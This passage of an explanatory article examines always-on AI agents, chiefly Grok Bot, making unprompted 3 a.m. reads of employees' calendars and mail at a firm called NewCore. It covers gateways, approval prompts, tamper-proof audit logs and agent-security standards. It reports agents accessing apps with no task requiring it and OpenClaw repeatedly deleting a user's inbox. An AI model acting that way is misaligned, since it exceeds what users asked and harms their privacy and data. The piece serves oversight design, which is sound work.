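NewCore's gateway kept all 31 requests from reaching the apps, but a gateway protects only the apps that a company connects through it. Cursor operates the Gmail connector itself, so a company that wants to use a gateway with Gmail would probably have to replace that connector with its own MCP server and block the original so that employees don't bypass the gateway. The gateway also needs credentials for many accounts, which makes it a target for attackers, and an outage stops every bot that depends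 on it.

NewCore sells this remedy, which is a reason to check whether a cheaper one would do. Okta listed its own Agent Gateway as a research release in July 2026, and AAIF also mentions OneCLI, an open-source gateway. A small firm worried about one mailbox could disconnect it from the agent.

### One calendar request at 3 a.m.

Suppose the platform activates an employee's bot at 3 a.m. The model finds a client meeting mentioned in its notes and sends a request to list the day's calendar entries.

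Under a standing grant, the permission the user gave when she connected her calendar still applies. Auto Review allows the read, Cursor's server attaches a valid token, and Google returns the entries. Google checks that the token is valid and covers calendars, but not whether anyone asked for the search. The entries enter the model's context, the turn ends, and in the morning she finds nothing about the search in the chat.

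An ordinary Google grant doesn't restrict access by time of day, so a company that wanted to limit access to working hours, perhaps 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., would set the limit at its gateway. The gateway would immediately refuse any request outside those hours. If the bot tried again at 8:05 a.m., the gateway would let the request through, even though the employee still hadn't asked for anything. If NewCore's 31 requests had been spread evenly around the clock over five working days, this limit would have blocked about 18 and allowed 13.

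Such a limit would also block a routine she had set for 7 a.m. to prepare her for the day. The gateway must also use her time zone, because Grok Bot's computers run in the United States, and 3 a.m. in New York is 10 a.m. in Tel Aviv.

With per-request approval, the gateway holds the request and sends an alert to her phone. She is asleep, so the request expires after three minutes, and in the morning she can see the attempt in the log. If the alert wakes her and she taps "Allow" to dismiss it, the read goes ahead as it would under a standing grant, except that she has a record of it.

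### The cost of asking every time

Approving each request individually becomes burdensome when most requests are legitimate. A bot that checks for support tickets every fifteen minutes would produce at least 96 approval prompts a day, 32 of them between midnight and 8 a.m. At ten seconds each, answering them would take at least 16 minutes a day, and someone would have to be awake all night to do it.

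Many people would start approving such prompts without reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. But someone who has approved ninety harmless requests in a row is less likely to look closely at the next one.

Requiring constant approval can also defeat the purpose of an always-on agent. SpaceXAI promised in the launch post that "jobs do not stall when you step away", but they do if the bot has to wait for someone to approve its actions by phone.

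For assigned work, a company can often let the bot read freely and approve only the result. SpaceXAI's September announcement described a recruiting bot that looks for candidates overnight and leaves a shortlist and draft messages for the recruiter to review in one batch in the morning. Grok Bot supports this because by default it drafts outgoing messages for the user to review. This arrangement would not have stopped the requests at NewCore, where the bots were only trying to read.

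Requiring approval only for unprompted requests would take much less of a reviewer's time. At the rate NewCore recorded, there would have been few enough approval prompts for a person to read properly. A gateway can't distinguish check-ins from routines by itself, so Cursor would have to label each request with what started the turn. The gateway could then allow requests from routines and hold those from check-ins for approval. Customers would have to trust the label, although they could test it with their own routines.

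### Records the bot does not write

A bot's account of its own work may be based on an incomplete history. To check that account, a company needs a record that the bot cannot edit, made by separate software that logs each request as it passes through. Profero's attacker could avoid leaving a trace in the bot's server logs, so the company should also keep the record on another machine.

Without a gateway, the obvious place to look for a record would have been the connected apps. Some editions of Google Workspace give administrators a log of the calls that outside applications make on a user's behalf, with the application's name and the operation. If NewCore's employees used Google for mail and calendars, successful reads would probably have appeared in that log under Grok's name.

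Other apps' logs might have shown less. Slack offers audit logs only to enterprise customers, and they mainly cover events such as sign-ins, app installations and file downloads, so a bot could read a channel without leaving an entry. GitHub's log mainly covers changes to an organisation's account, though enterprise customers can also log calls from outside software.

Even a complete log from Google would not show whether a routine, another bot or a check-in was behind a read at 3 a.m.

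Cursor's Action Recording feature can supply some of that information to Enterprise customers. It logs every tool call, how the call ended, and whether Auto Review, a hook or the user allowed it. If the company exports the records to its own server, it can group them by bot and by turn, which would show whether 31 requests came from 31 turns or only a few.

Action Recording is off by default. It leaves out the inputs to each call, so it would show that the bot searched a calendar but not which week it searched. SpaceXAI lists routine runs among the recorded events but not check-ins, so a check-in might appear only as tool calls with no routine run recorded alongside them.

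Cursor keeps a separate audit log, also for Enterprise customers only. It records when someone creates, changes or deletes a routine and when a member connects an app or revokes access, but it does not record the bots' actions. An investigator could use it to check whether a routine existed when a request went out.

Both of Cursor's records are independent of the model that answers in the chat, but not of the companies behind Grok Bot. If the records matched a log from the customer's own gateway, the two together would be stronger evidence than either source alone.

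### What the standards cover

MCP's rules deal mainly with whether a client has permission to call a server. According to Winterford and colleagues, the March 2025 version required OAuth 2.1 wherever a server needed authorisation. A June revision required clients to name the server a token was for, and barred servers from passing that token on to other services. These rules make stolen or misdirected tokens less useful, but they would not have stopped the NewCore requests, which used permissions the employees had given.

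Before a further revision dated 28 July 2026, AAIF reported that every request would include the client's identity. A gateway could then recognise a request from Grok Bot without tracking an earlier session. But the client's identity does not show whether a person asked for the search.

Winterford and colleagues also describe a draft extension to OAuth, written by current and former Okta architects, that would let a company set central rules for which apps an agent may use on an employee's behalf. The security team would then decide, rather than each employee and app.

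OWASP, a software security nonprofit, published a list of the top ten security risks for AI agents in December 2025. One entry covers agents that misuse identities and privileges, including those inherited from a user. OWASP also recommends giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. That advice fits the NewCore case better than a rule about permissions, because the bots had permission to read the apps but no task that required it.

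The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes widely used security guidance. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations might identify agents, authorise them and log their actions. The centre asked for comments on the paper, which proposes a project and places no obligations on vendors.

### How two other products handle background work

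OpenClaw disclosed more about its heartbeat than xAI did about check-ins. In early 2026, its documentation gave the usual interval as 30 minutes and explained how to turn the heartbeat off by setting the interval to zero, or restrict it to certain hours. The standard instruction to the model, also public, was to follow a checklist the user could edit and not to infer tasks from old conversations.

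A similar instruction might have prevented the requests at NewCore, if the model had followed it. But OpenClaw's openness did not make it safe in other respects. It kept deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Krebs on Security.

OpenAI asked for consent more directly when it introduced ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025. Pulse does research overnight and presents the results as cards in the morning. OpenAI left its connections to Gmail and Google Calendar off by default, and users who turned them on could turn them off again in the settings. Pulse does much less than Grok Bot, so it needed fewer controls. Its users could also see from each morning's cards that it had been working, whereas NewCore's employees had only the alerts from their own gateway.
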